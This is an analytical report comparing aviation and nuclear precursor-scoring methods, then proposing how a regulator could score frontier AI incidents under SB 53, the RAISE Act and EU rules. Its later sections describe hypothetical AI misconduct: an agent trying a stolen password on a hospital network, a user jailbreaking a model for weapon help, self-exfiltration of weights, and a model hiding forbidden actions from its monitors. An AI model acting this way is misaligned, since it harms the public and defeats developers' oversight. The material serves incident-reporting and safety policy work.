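ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) describes the later version, which runs from 1 to 2,500 and lets organizations set their own values. On the draft matrix, the two airliners would score 100 if the assessor judged the remaining barriers "limited" and 300 if "minimal". The assessor does not have to name the barrier that stopped the accident, which avoids the argument over whether the controller's action was a late recovery. But the assessor then has to sum up in one word, such as "limited",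 everything that ERCS records barrier by barrier.

ICAO notes in its guidance that the most credible accident may be milder than the worst accident, which assessors usually consider in an ordinary risk matrix. ERCS uses the "worst likely" accident, which falls between the two.

### The Risk Analysis Tool

EUROCONTROL, the European organization for the safety of air navigation, developed the Risk Analysis Tool (RAT) for events involving air traffic control. The tool scores how close the aircraft came, how fast they were closing, and how far controllers and pilots had the situation under control. EUROCONTROL's *RAT Guidance Material* (2020) explains that the control score is meant to separate skill from luck. A narrow gap that controllers and pilots achieved deliberately is less worrying than the same gap reached by chance.

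The event with the two airliners gets these points under EASA's 2014 tables:

| Criterion | What happened | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 60 percent of the required distance horizontally, 30 percent vertically | 3 | 10 |
| Speed of closing | 160 knots horizontally, 3,000 feet per minute vertically | 4 | 5 |
| Detection | The controller saw the conflict | 0 | 5 |
| Planning | Inadequate | 3 | 5 |
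| Execution | Inadequate by the controller, correct by the pilots | 3 | 15 |
| Ground-based conflict alert | Not applicable | 0 | 5 |
| Recovery | Correct by the controller and the pilots | 0 | 25 |
| Onboard collision avoidance | Needed but did not trigger | 10 | 10 |
| Pilots' response to collision avoidance | Not applicable | 0 | 15 |

Separation is scored on the better of the two percentages, since either distance is enough to keep the aircraft apart, while closing speed is scored on the worse of the two. The total is 23, which makes the event a "major incident" (18 to 30). Scores of 10 to 17 are "significant incidents", and the class above major is "serious incident". EASA revised its guidance on the tool the following year, in *Maintenance of the acceptable means of compliance and guidance material* (2015).

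The tool also separately scores air traffic control's part in the event. That score is 13 here, a significant incident, because the controller did not cause the collision avoidance systems to fail. An organization can therefore see its own contribution separately from the overall danger.

RAT handles missing facts differently from ERCS. The panel scoring the event leaves a question blank if nobody knows the answer or the panel cannot agree on one. Each answered criterion adds its share to a *reliability factor*, which reaches 100 when every question is answered. If the factor is below 70, the event's class becomes "not determined", whatever its points.

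This safeguard can fail to flag missing information that matters to the score. Suppose nobody knows whether the collision avoidance systems triggered or how the pilots responded. Both criteria stay blank, the reliability factor falls to 80, and the total drops from 23 to 13. The event becomes a significant incident instead of a major one. The result still counts as reliable, even though the missing information was worth almost half the points, because the factor measures only how much of the form is complete.

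For a technical failure, such as the loss of a radar display, assessors look up a predefined severity based on the worst credible effect. A failure on a quiet night gets the same score as one at the busiest hour, because traffic at the time is a matter of luck. The tool can also estimate how likely an event is to recur, based on weaknesses in procedures, equipment or staffing, whereas ERCS and ARMS rate only the single event.

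### What each method needs to know

An ERCS analyst needs to know only what happened, how large the aircraft was and which barriers remained, while an NRC analyst needs a plant model and failure rates. Chakib lists rapid assessment among the advantages of this kind of scoring. RAT takes longer because it relies on a completed investigation, although EUROCONTROL estimates that an investigator can learn it in about a day and a half.

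This makes barrier scoring attractive for a technology that has no established failure models. An AI regulator could start scoring events as soon as it had a list of barriers and weights, but it could not reuse aviation's. ICAO's guidance says that ARMS was not designed for use outside aviation and that even other aviation organizations need a barrier model adapted to their own work. The ERCS regulation gives its weights without explaining how they were chosen, so it provides no method for setting new ones.

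Fixed weights also ignore how reliable each barrier is and whether barriers can fail together, both of which a plant model can represent. A warning system adds 3 points whether it is new or often breaks down. If one electrical fault could disable both the warning system and the radio needed for a late recovery, the analyst still adds their weights as if they were independent. A fault tree can include that fault as a cause of both failures.

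The ERCS formula also has no equivalent of the NRC's exposure period, so it suits events better than degraded conditions, which made up most of the NRC's precursors in 2024.

### Whether assessors agree

ICAO's guidance calls ARMS "far less subjective" than an ordinary risk matrix in judging likelihood, because assessors look back at a past event instead of guessing how often it will recur. This is reasonable, but the guidance gives no figures on how often two assessors reach the same score.

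EUROCONTROL advises organizations to set up panels that can adjust a RAT result in exceptional cases and record why. Assessors can hide the running total so that it does not influence their answers. The guidance describes the result as a starting point for discussion, not "the golden truth". Some points still depend on expert judgment. For example, no standard distance applies when aircraft meet on a runway, so the panel chooses a separation score between 0 and 10.

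NRC analysts also have to make assumptions that others could dispute, but a second analyst reviews those assumptions. Under ERCS, the national authority or EASA reviews the score in an event report, corrects it if necessary and endorses it. The rules do not require a second, independent scoring.

On 31 March 2026, each member state had to send the Commission and EASA a report on its use of ERCS, and it must send another every five years. The reports could show how consistently authorities apply the scheme, but the regulation does not require states to test whether their assessors agree or to publish their findings.

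### What the number means

The two airliners' score of X2 is worth 10,000, a hundredth of the value for an actual collision. The regulation assigns these values so that authorities can add up and compare events. Unlike an NRC score, they are not calculated probabilities, and the regulation provides no evidence that the airliners had a 1 percent chance of colliding.

Treating the values as probabilities would also imply failure rates for the barriers. Two points of weight equal one step on the scale, and each step is a factor of ten. A warning system, with a weight of 3, would fail about one time in 30, and good design, with a weight of 5, about one time in 300. These rates might be roughly right for some aircraft, but the regulation does not derive them from failure data. An ERCS score is an ordered rating, so we can conclude that X2 is more serious than X3, but not that it is exactly ten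 times as serious.

The distinction matters when someone adds scores. Werfelman reports that EASA used totals from an early version of the scheme to compare types of accident involving airlines and some business aircraft between 2013 and 2017. Running off the runway and loss of control had the highest totals. Such rankings depend partly on the tenfold step. One X1 event scores 100,000, so it outweighs fifty X3 events, which total 50,000. If each step were a factor of three, close to the steps in the ARMS draft, the X1 event would equal only nine X3 events, and the fifty would outweigh it.

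## How well the scores have tracked real danger

A few high scores dominate the NRC's record, just as they can dominate EASA's totals. From 2015 to 2024 the agency counted 74 reactor precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Hunter reports that two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk. Both were losses of outside power, and both scored above 1 in 10,000. On average, these two each carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others.

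### Counting precursors and adding up their risk

The NRC tracks precursors both by counting them and by adding up their risk in a figure called the ASP index. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If ten precursors score 3 in a million each in one year and a single precursor scores 300 in a million the next, the count falls from ten to one while the total risk rises tenfold.

Something similar happened after Three Mile Island. The annual number of precursors nearly doubled, partly because more reactors were running, but the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Sattison gives 169 precursors for the eleven years to 1979 and 58 for 1980 and 1981 together.

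A count is good at revealing widespread weaknesses, such as poor maintenance of diesel generators. The total is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but a single event, or one wrong assumption about that event, can change it a lot.

The NRC also tests whether precursors are becoming more or less frequent. It reports a trend if a pattern as strong as the one observed would arise by chance no more than 5 percent of the time. For 2015 to 2024 it ran nine such tests, on all precursors and on groups such as diesel generator failures. Eight found no trend. The ninth found a decrease at boiling-water reactors, one of the two American designs, with a result exactly at the 5 percent limit. That decrease is weak evidence of a real change, because nine independent tests would produce at least one false trend about 37 percent of the time. The 37 percent figure is rough, since these tests share many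 of the same events. The ASP index also showed no trend.

Hunter takes the lack of rising trends as a sign that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight are working, but the tests are not strong enough evidence for that. A moderate increase would be easy to miss with only ten annual counts, and the test on important precursors included only two events. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years, which ties the program's record, yet the test still found no trend.

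Changes in reporting complicate comparisons over longer periods. Precursors made up about 0.9 percent of the reports contractors screened for 1969 to 1979 and about 6 percent of the reports from 2024, but the plants did not become seven times more dangerous. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, attributes an earlier rise of this kind mainly to the NRC's decision to stop requiring reports of minor events. Plants sent in 3,861 reports in 1981 and 370 in fiscal year 2013.

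### Comparing the scores with accidents and plant models

If the scores are accurate, they should add up to roughly the number of accidents that happen. A hundred precursors that each had a 1 percent chance of core damage should go with about one damaged core. Dividing the sum of the scores by the reactor-years in which the precursors occurred gives an estimate of core damage frequency:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of precursor scores ÷ reactor-years of operation

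In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018), Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues made this calculation for four groups of countries. They kept the major accidents separate from the precursors, so the two can be compared. The third column below shows their estimates multiplied by the reactor-years.

| Region | Precursor estimate per 10,000 reactor-years | Damaged cores the precursors imply | Damaged cores in major accidents |
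|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1 (Three Mile Island) |
| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3 (Fukushima Daiichi) |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1 (Chernobyl) |

The precursors imply about three damaged cores, and three accidents actually damaged five. That is encouraging, but three accidents are too few for a precise test, because they are consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.6 to 9. The scores for events outside the United States are also crude, because Wheatley and colleagues converted them from ratings on an international severity scale.

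The large miss is in the row with Japan. An earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima accident, and ordinary equipment failures in earlier years had given little indication of that danger. The neighboring Fukushima Daini plant also came close to an accident, but its operators kept control with the help of the only one of its four outside power lines that survived. This near-miss was a textbook precursor, but the same tsunami caused it, so it came too late to serve as a warning.

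Precursor estimates also agree fairly well with plant risk models. Wheatley and colleagues estimate 0.6 core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years for American reactors since 1980. They consider this consistent with the plant models, which estimate fewer than 1 per 10,000 reactor-years and perhaps as few as 0.1 at the best plants. The actual record of no such accidents in 3,440 reactor-years also fits, but it hardly narrows the range. At the estimated rate, 0.2 accidents would be expected over that period, with an 81 percent chance of none. At five times that rate, the chance of none would still be 36 percent.

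The agreement between scores and models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because NRC analysts use plant models to calculate the scores. If a model leaves out a way of failing, both the model's risk estimate and the scores can be too low. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models had not captured 30 percent of the precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010. Analysts found those gaps because the events happened, so events are worth studying even where a detailed model exists. The gaps are also a reason to doubt low scores for unfamiliar kinds of events.

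Wheatley and colleagues find that the American estimate fell by a factor of about a hundred after Three Mile Island, and they credit changes the NRC required and lessons the industry learned. Sattison warns against reading long-term risk trends from the program's reports, because the NRC kept changing its screening criteria and models. His objection applies least to the first part of the fall, when the estimate dropped by a factor of 14, because analysts used the same criteria and process for 1980 and 1981 as for the earlier years.

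### Whether minor events predict major ones

Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, claimed in 1931 that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety programs since then rely on the assumption that reducing minor events will reduce major ones in proportion, which holds only if both have the same causes.

Sattison lists the NRC's precursors for each year from 1987 to 1997 by score. Each year from 1987 to 1990 had between 28 and 33 precursors, none of which scored as high as 1 in 1,000. Three events reached that score, in 1991, 1994 and 1996, although 1994 and 1996 had only 9 and 14 precursors in total. A regulator who used the annual count to forecast the worst events would have expected them in the wrong years.

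Among less extreme events, lower- and higher-scoring precursors did decline together. Precursors scoring below 1 in 10,000 fell from about 23 a year in 1987–1990 to 8 a year in 1994–1997, and those scoring higher fell from 7.5 to 1.5. Some of this decline may come from the scoring, since the NRC switched to more detailed models for the events of 1994. Both sets of figures cover a whole industry, so they don't show whether a plant with many small precursors is more likely than other plants to have a large one. That would be more useful to know for a license review, which concerns a single developer.

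### Davis-Besse in 2002

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only the vessel's stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, was still holding back the reactor's pressure. If the lining had burst, coolant would have poured out through the hole.

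The owner's investigation concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking since the mid-1990s and that the steel had been corroding for at least four years. Workers had seen boric acid deposits on the lid during earlier refueling shutdowns but had not cleaned them all off or looked underneath. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for a nozzle inspection by the end of the year, then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

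The NRC eventually scored the condition at 6 in 1,000. The dates show how little that score could have contributed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | The nozzle probably starts to leak |
| March 2002 | Workers find the cavity |
| March 2004 | The NRC allows the plant to restart |
| September 2004 | The NRC publishes a preliminary score |
| 2005 | The NRC publishes the final score |

The program can score only the dangers that people have discovered. The Davis-Besse plant had one of the most dangerous degraded conditions in the program's history for years before someone inspected the reactor lid and found it.

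The score also came too late to influence the decision to restart. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, makes the same complaint about the whole program, which he considers useless. He argues that by the time an analysis is finished, the plant and the industry have already made or planned the necessary repairs, and he knows of no case in which a score sped up or delayed a repair.

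This criticism is too harsh on the program as a source of knowledge. Of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, about half came from the program's own analyses rather than inspectors' ratings. But Lochbaum's point about timing is serious for licensing. A regulator that waited for a final score would have started its review of Davis-Besse about three years after the discovery. The NRC's initial estimates, made within days, would be more useful than its final scores for deciding when to open a review.

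### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Unlike at Davis-Besse, where nobody had looked under the deposits, several organizations had been collecting evidence of the danger for years.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a published route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shoreline would have had about 75 feet of vertical clearance from an airliner on that approach, and less if it strayed toward the middle of the river. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026),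 a presentation to the board, found that 49 percent of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded an altitude limit at least once.

The board's chairwoman gave Congress the investigation's analysis in Homendy (2026), *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. It brings together several counts of close encounters around the airport, and WFDD, a public radio station, reported another from the early investigation:

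| What the source recorded | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |
| Airplanes and helicopters within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 in total |
| Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 1,000 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 in total |
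| Helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 within 500 feet of an airplane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 in total |
| Commands from onboard collision avoidance systems to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 | 15 a month |
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 in total |

The numbers differ so much because no standard definition of a close encounter existed. An analyst could have called the airspace alarming or unremarkable, depending on the row chosen. Even so, a map of the radar-recorded encounters on the two routes showed several clusters, including one in the area where the collision happened.

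Years of safe passes could not prove that the route was safe. If an event has not happened in *n* attempts, a common rule of thumb is that its probability per attempt could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Up to the time of the collision, the radar data included roughly 350 encounters within 500 feet and no collisions, so the chance per encounter could have been as high as 0.9 percent. With an average of 5.6 encounters a month, these data alone could not have ruled out an average of one collision every 21 months.

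Homendy gave several reasons why nobody acted on the evidence. One was that the FAA, which runs American air traffic control, had the data but did not use it to track danger. Its automated system produced 874 reports of possible risk around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none of them as a near mid-air collision. They looked mainly at whether controllers had followed the rules. An FAA safety manager said that reviewers differed in how they judged the possibility of a collision and did not normally search for voluntary reports about the same events.

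Information also failed to reach the helicopter pilots. Pilots of an aircraft without a collision avoidance system might never learn that they had set off an alarm in an airliner. The Army had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and its brigade in Washington had filed no reports of near mid-air collisions. When one helicopter operator learned of its part in such events, it changed its procedures.

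The controllers in the tower, however, had identified the problem. After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Higher-level managers did not adopt it, and group members recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying such markings were for hazards on the ground.

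In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to regularly review routes and available data or to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

A scoring rule would have helped with part of this. The European scheme would rate as red a near-collision between an airliner and a helicopter that only a late recovery prevented, and a reviewer could not have lowered the rating because everyone had followed procedure. But a score would not have led managers to move the route, because controllers had already told them where the danger was and they were not required to act.

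### Why near-misses reassure people

Repeated near-misses can make people less cautious, as Dillon and Tinsley showed in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who was short of time and had skipped investigating a possible design flaw. Each participant read one of three endings: the spacecraft worked normally, the flaw caused a problem but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission, or the flaw caused the same problem and the spacecraft was lost.

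The manager had made the same decisions each time, but participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the loss. This is a mistake in reasoning, because the lucky escape, unlike the trouble-free mission, proved that the flaw was real.

In another experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on through a forecast storm. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, although everyone had the same information about the odds of damage.

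The collision near Washington fits the pattern, although a laboratory task cannot reproduce the pressures of a control tower. Controllers had often let pilots keep themselves apart by sight, and according to Homendy, each success made it harder for a busy controller to notice when the arrangement was failing. Alarms had also become routine. In the half hour before the collision, a conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. An earlier study of American air traffic control estimated that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts were a nuisance.

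How people describe a near-miss also affects what they do next. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became complacent when they saw an event as a disaster that had been avoided, but not as one that had almost happened. A conditional probability encourages the second view because it measures how likely the disaster was. These experiments did not test whether a number such as "6 in 1,000" has that effect on managers or regulators.

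### Accidents that did not happen

Defenders of precursor programs reply that the accidents these programs prevent never enter the record. When someone repairs a valve, retrains a crew or moves a flight path because of a near-miss, there may be no way to show that an accident would have followed. Defenders therefore argue that judging the method by Davis-Besse and Washington alone counts its failures and leaves out its successes.

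Supporters of the scores can use this argument to excuse any result. If no accident follows a high score, they can credit the repairs, while a critic can say that the score was too high. The absence of accidents cannot show who is right, particularly when the expected number of accidents was less than one.

Tracing a specific warning to the change it led to gives better evidence. The helicopter operator that revised its procedures is a small example, although nobody has shown that the revision prevented a collision. The fall in estimated risk after Three Mile Island is a larger example, because it followed changes the NRC ordered and analysts used the same method to estimate risk before and after. But an accident prompted those changes, so they are better evidence for acting on operating experience than for scoring it.

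In March 2025, less than two months after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. If it had done so when the controllers first asked, the change would have been a success, but its only recorded effect would have been longer trips for some helicopters.

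## Choosing which AI accidents and events to score

Before a regulator can judge whether a frontier AI event came close to an accident, it must choose which accident to measure against. The controllers in Washington knew which accident they wanted to prevent, and NRC analysts measure every event against core damage, but there is no agreed accident for frontier AI. The regulator must also decide which harmless events developers have to report, because existing laws cover very few of them.

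### Why core damage works as an end state

Engineers can establish whether a core is damaged, and the damage comes before harm to the public. The core is still inside a containment building, and the authorities can still evacuate nearby residents. The NRC can therefore score an event without estimating how the wind would blow or how many people would fall ill. Most routes to a large release of radiation pass through core damage, so a single end state covers them.

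AI accidents have less in common with one another than reactor accidents do, so a regulator would probably need several end states. For each, it would want a *marker*, a recognizable earlier stage that most routes to the accident pass through. The regulator would use these markers the way reactor analysts use core damage.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) offers a starting list. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

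- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The shared threshold for harm is useful because it puts very different accidents on a comparable footing.

### A weapon built with a model's help

An attack that killed more than 50 people would be hard to miss, although investigators might need weeks to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one. They might never discover the model's part in it, particularly if the attackers ran a downloadable model on their own computers and kept no logs. SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, so investigators would have to compare the model's answers with what the attackers could have found in public sources.

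A workable marker is the moment when a model gives someone outside a test help that specialists judge to be expert-level. The recipient still needs materials and laboratory skill and has to avoid the police. These obstacles resemble the containment building. The developer can look for the marker in its own records without knowing what the recipient intended.

Because this marker depends on opinion, two specialists could easily disagree about whether an answer was expert-level, while engineers would rarely disagree about whether a reactor core had melted. A patient attacker could also avoid reaching the marker in any single conversation by collecting the help in harmless-looking pieces from several accounts.

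### A severe cyberattack

SB 53's wording on cyberattacks excludes those in which a person closely supervises the model. A regulator choosing an end state should drop that condition, because a hospital network outage is just as dangerous whether or not a person was supervising the model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can voluntarily follow to help them comply with the EU AI Act, has no such condition. Its shortest reporting deadline is for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

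People would notice a large outage at once, but adding up a billion dollars of damage could take months. The rules for adding it up also vary. For example, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes any fall in a company's share value.

A better marker is when an agent, or a person using one, gains enough unauthorized control of an important system to shut it down or destroy its data. This is the easiest of the markers to verify because break-ins usually leave traces on the victim's computers as well as the developer's, so investigators can compare the two sets of records. The regulator would have to list the important systems in advance, but governments already designate critical infrastructure for other purposes.

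### Loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of losing control of an AI system and found no consensus. Some definitions require that humans have no clear path to regaining control, while the EU code does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which, read literally, would cover an agent that edits the wrong file.

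Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They separate deviation from bounded loss of control using the economic threshold that US agencies apply to national-level emergencies.

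Bounded loss of control is the most practical end state to score against. Deviations are too common and too mild, and no regulator would survive a strict loss of control to check its scores. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions of loss of control encourage people to raise false alarms over events that fall well short of it.

They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access, permissions and capability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. This state exists before anything has gone wrong, so it is closer to a degraded condition than to core damage.

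A more suitable marker is that a model is running, or its weights are stored, somewhere the developer can no longer shut down the model or delete the weights. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) The EU code already defines part of this as exfiltration, which covers access to the weights or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorized person. The regulator should count a transfer but not access alone, because someone who has only accessed the weights has not yet moved them beyond the developer's control. The marker does not work for models that anyone can download, because their developers gave up that control at release.

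### How the choice changes what counts as close

Three invented events show how much depends on the end state. In the first, the agent described earlier tried to get into a hospital's network with a password it had found.

| Event | Weapon marker | Cyberattack marker | Loss-of-control marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries a password on a hospital's network, and a second login check blocks it | Not close | One barrier away | Several barriers away, since the developer can still stop the agent |
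| A novelist talks a model past its refusals, gets expert-level help with a biological weapon and deletes it | Reached | Not close | Not close |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and police seize the server the next day | Few barriers left | Few barriers left | Reached |

A regulator concerned only with cyberattacks would ignore the novelist, and one using the senators' definition would say the hospital agent was already out of control. ERCS analysts choose the most likely accident, but an AI analyst should score an event against every end state and keep the highest result, because an event such as the theft of weights can lead to all of them.

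Measuring to the marker also gives a very different score from measuring to the harm. Suppose the hospital's second login check fails one time in 50, and an agent that gets past it controls the network. Suppose also that such control leads to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries one time in 1,000. The event then scores one in 50 when measured to the marker and one in 50,000 when measured to the harm, so a threshold designed for one scale would be useless on the other.

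The marker is better because the one-in-1,000 figure is close to a guess. But with the marker, control of a small clinic and control of a national payment system would count equally. The regulator could correct for this by adding a severity letter, as European aviation does.

Once an event reaches a marker, there is nothing left to score. Even if no one was hurt, the regulator should investigate it as an accident, which is how the NRC treats Three Mile Island.

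### Near-misses and hazards in AI

Definitions of AI incidents differ on whether harmless events count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions, including the OECD's, require actual harm. The public AI Incident Database also accepts a "near harm event". The EU code defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". This definition does not specify how likely the serious incident had to be, so almost any failed safeguard could qualify.

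*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes four stages. A *hazard* is a flaw in a system, and it becomes a *situation* when the system meets the outside world. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm, and a *harm event* is one that did. Wei and Heim count only near misses and harm events as incidents.

If a developer's monitoring fails for a week while customers use its model and nothing happens, that counts as a situation on their scale, not an incident. In nuclear terms it is a degraded condition, the type of event behind most of the NRC's precursors in 2024. A regulator that collected only near misses would leave such events out.

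### What developers must report when no one is hurt

SB 53 requires developers to report four types of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Only the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, can occur without harm. Under this definition, a developer does not have to report stolen weights unless the theft results in death or injury.

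The current laws and the code compare as follows:

| Text | Events without harm | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Some deception of the developer by a model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it |
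| EU AI Act | None | The Commission and national authorities, for serious incidents only | "Without undue delay" for general-purpose models |
| EU code of practice | Possibly exfiltration of weights; near misses only indirectly | AI Office (part of the Commission) and, where applicable, national authorities | 5 days for exfiltration; no fixed limit for near misses |

Both American laws also require a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline is much harder to delay than California's because the reporting period can start before the developer has finished investigating.

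An earlier version of New York's law would have given analysts more events to score. That version covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. These could include the theft or "escape" of a model, or a model acting without a user's request. The final version adopted California's definition instead.

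Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident means actual harm, such as a death, a breach of fundamental rights or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. *Recital 115* says that the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk should report such incidents without undue delay. Providers of high-risk AI systems have a separate reporting duty, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the Commission's draft guidance lists early warning as one of that duty's purposes. But a duty that begins only after harm cannot give early warning of a first accident.

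It is unclear whether the EU code requires developers to report a theft of model weights that has hurt no one. The code's deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", appears to cover such a theft. But the deadline applies to serious incidents, and under the code's glossary the AI Act's definitions take precedence. A developer could argue that a theft without victims is not yet a serious incident, and the AI Office could answer that stolen weights are harm to property. The Commission should settle this before a theft happens.

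The AI Office learns of near misses more slowly. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, another copy of the code, lists them among the events that may require a developer to reassess its safety framework or update the report it has filed on a model. The developer should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" and share it within five business days of confirming it. A near miss at another company with a similar model can also be a reason to update, but only if that company discloses it. A serious loss of effectiveness in a safeguard can trigger the same reassessment, so the code goes further on degraded conditions than the American laws do.

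Developers' own policies do not clearly fill these gaps. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident response plans with thresholds for escalation, which could be a basis for reporting.

### The clause on deception

SB 53's fourth type of incident occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

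These conditions exclude an agent that openly ignores an instruction, because it has not deceived anyone, and an agent that lies to a customer, because it has not deceived its developer. The law also leaves "deceptive techniques" undefined, so a developer might argue that a model produced a false log entry by mistake. The EU code avoids some of this argument by defining deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which an investigator can check without deciding what the model intended.

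The condition about risk is harder to apply. Suppose a developer believes its model would hide a forbidden action in one task out of 10,000, then catches the model doing so, investigates, and finds that the true rate is one in 100. The hidden action did no damage, so the danger has not increased, but the developer now knows that the danger was much greater than it had thought. The word "demonstrates" suggests that such a discovery should count. An NRC score would leave it out, because the score rates a single event.

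SB 53 also does not specify how large an increase is material. If the chance of a catastrophe rises from one in a billion to one in ten million, it is a hundred times higher but still below the NRC's precursor threshold. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether to report such an increase.

For this type of incident, California's AI safety law requires evidence of increased risk, and the catastrophe never has to happen. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* overstates the test by describing the incident as one in which a whistleblower "accurately predicts" a catastrophe. But the description does show how much an employee would have to establish before knowing whether the law covered the event.

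The main argument for the condition is that it keeps trivial reports away from a small government office. But the developer then judges the risk before the regulator has heard of the event, so the regulator cannot correct a bad judgment. An AI law should divide the work as the NRC and its license holders do. Developers should have to report every case in which a model hides a forbidden action from their monitoring, and the regulator's analysts should estimate the risk.

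### A draft screening list

The NRC's screening criteria translate fairly well. An AI analyst would keep a report for further study if any of these statements were true:

1. An agent did something that neither its developer nor its user had authorized, and at least one safeguard meant to prevent it failed.
2. The event was a recognized starting point for an end state, such as an agent trying to enter someone else's computer system, unauthorized access to a model's weights, or a user getting past the safeguards on weapons.
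3. A safeguard that the developer relies on would not have worked for more than an hour while a model was in use, or for any length of time if a second safeguard was also out of action.
4. A model hid a forbidden action from the people or software monitoring it, outside a test designed to produce that behavior.
5. An analyst, an employee or an outsider gave a good reason to think that the event could have reached an end state, even though it fits none of the other statements.

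The first statement corresponds to a reactor trip with a complication, and the third to a safety system that could not perform its function, including windowed events. The one-hour limit is a placeholder that the regulator should adjust once it knows how many reports it receives. The last statement follows the National Academy of Engineering committee's advice to accept reports of events that match no definition.

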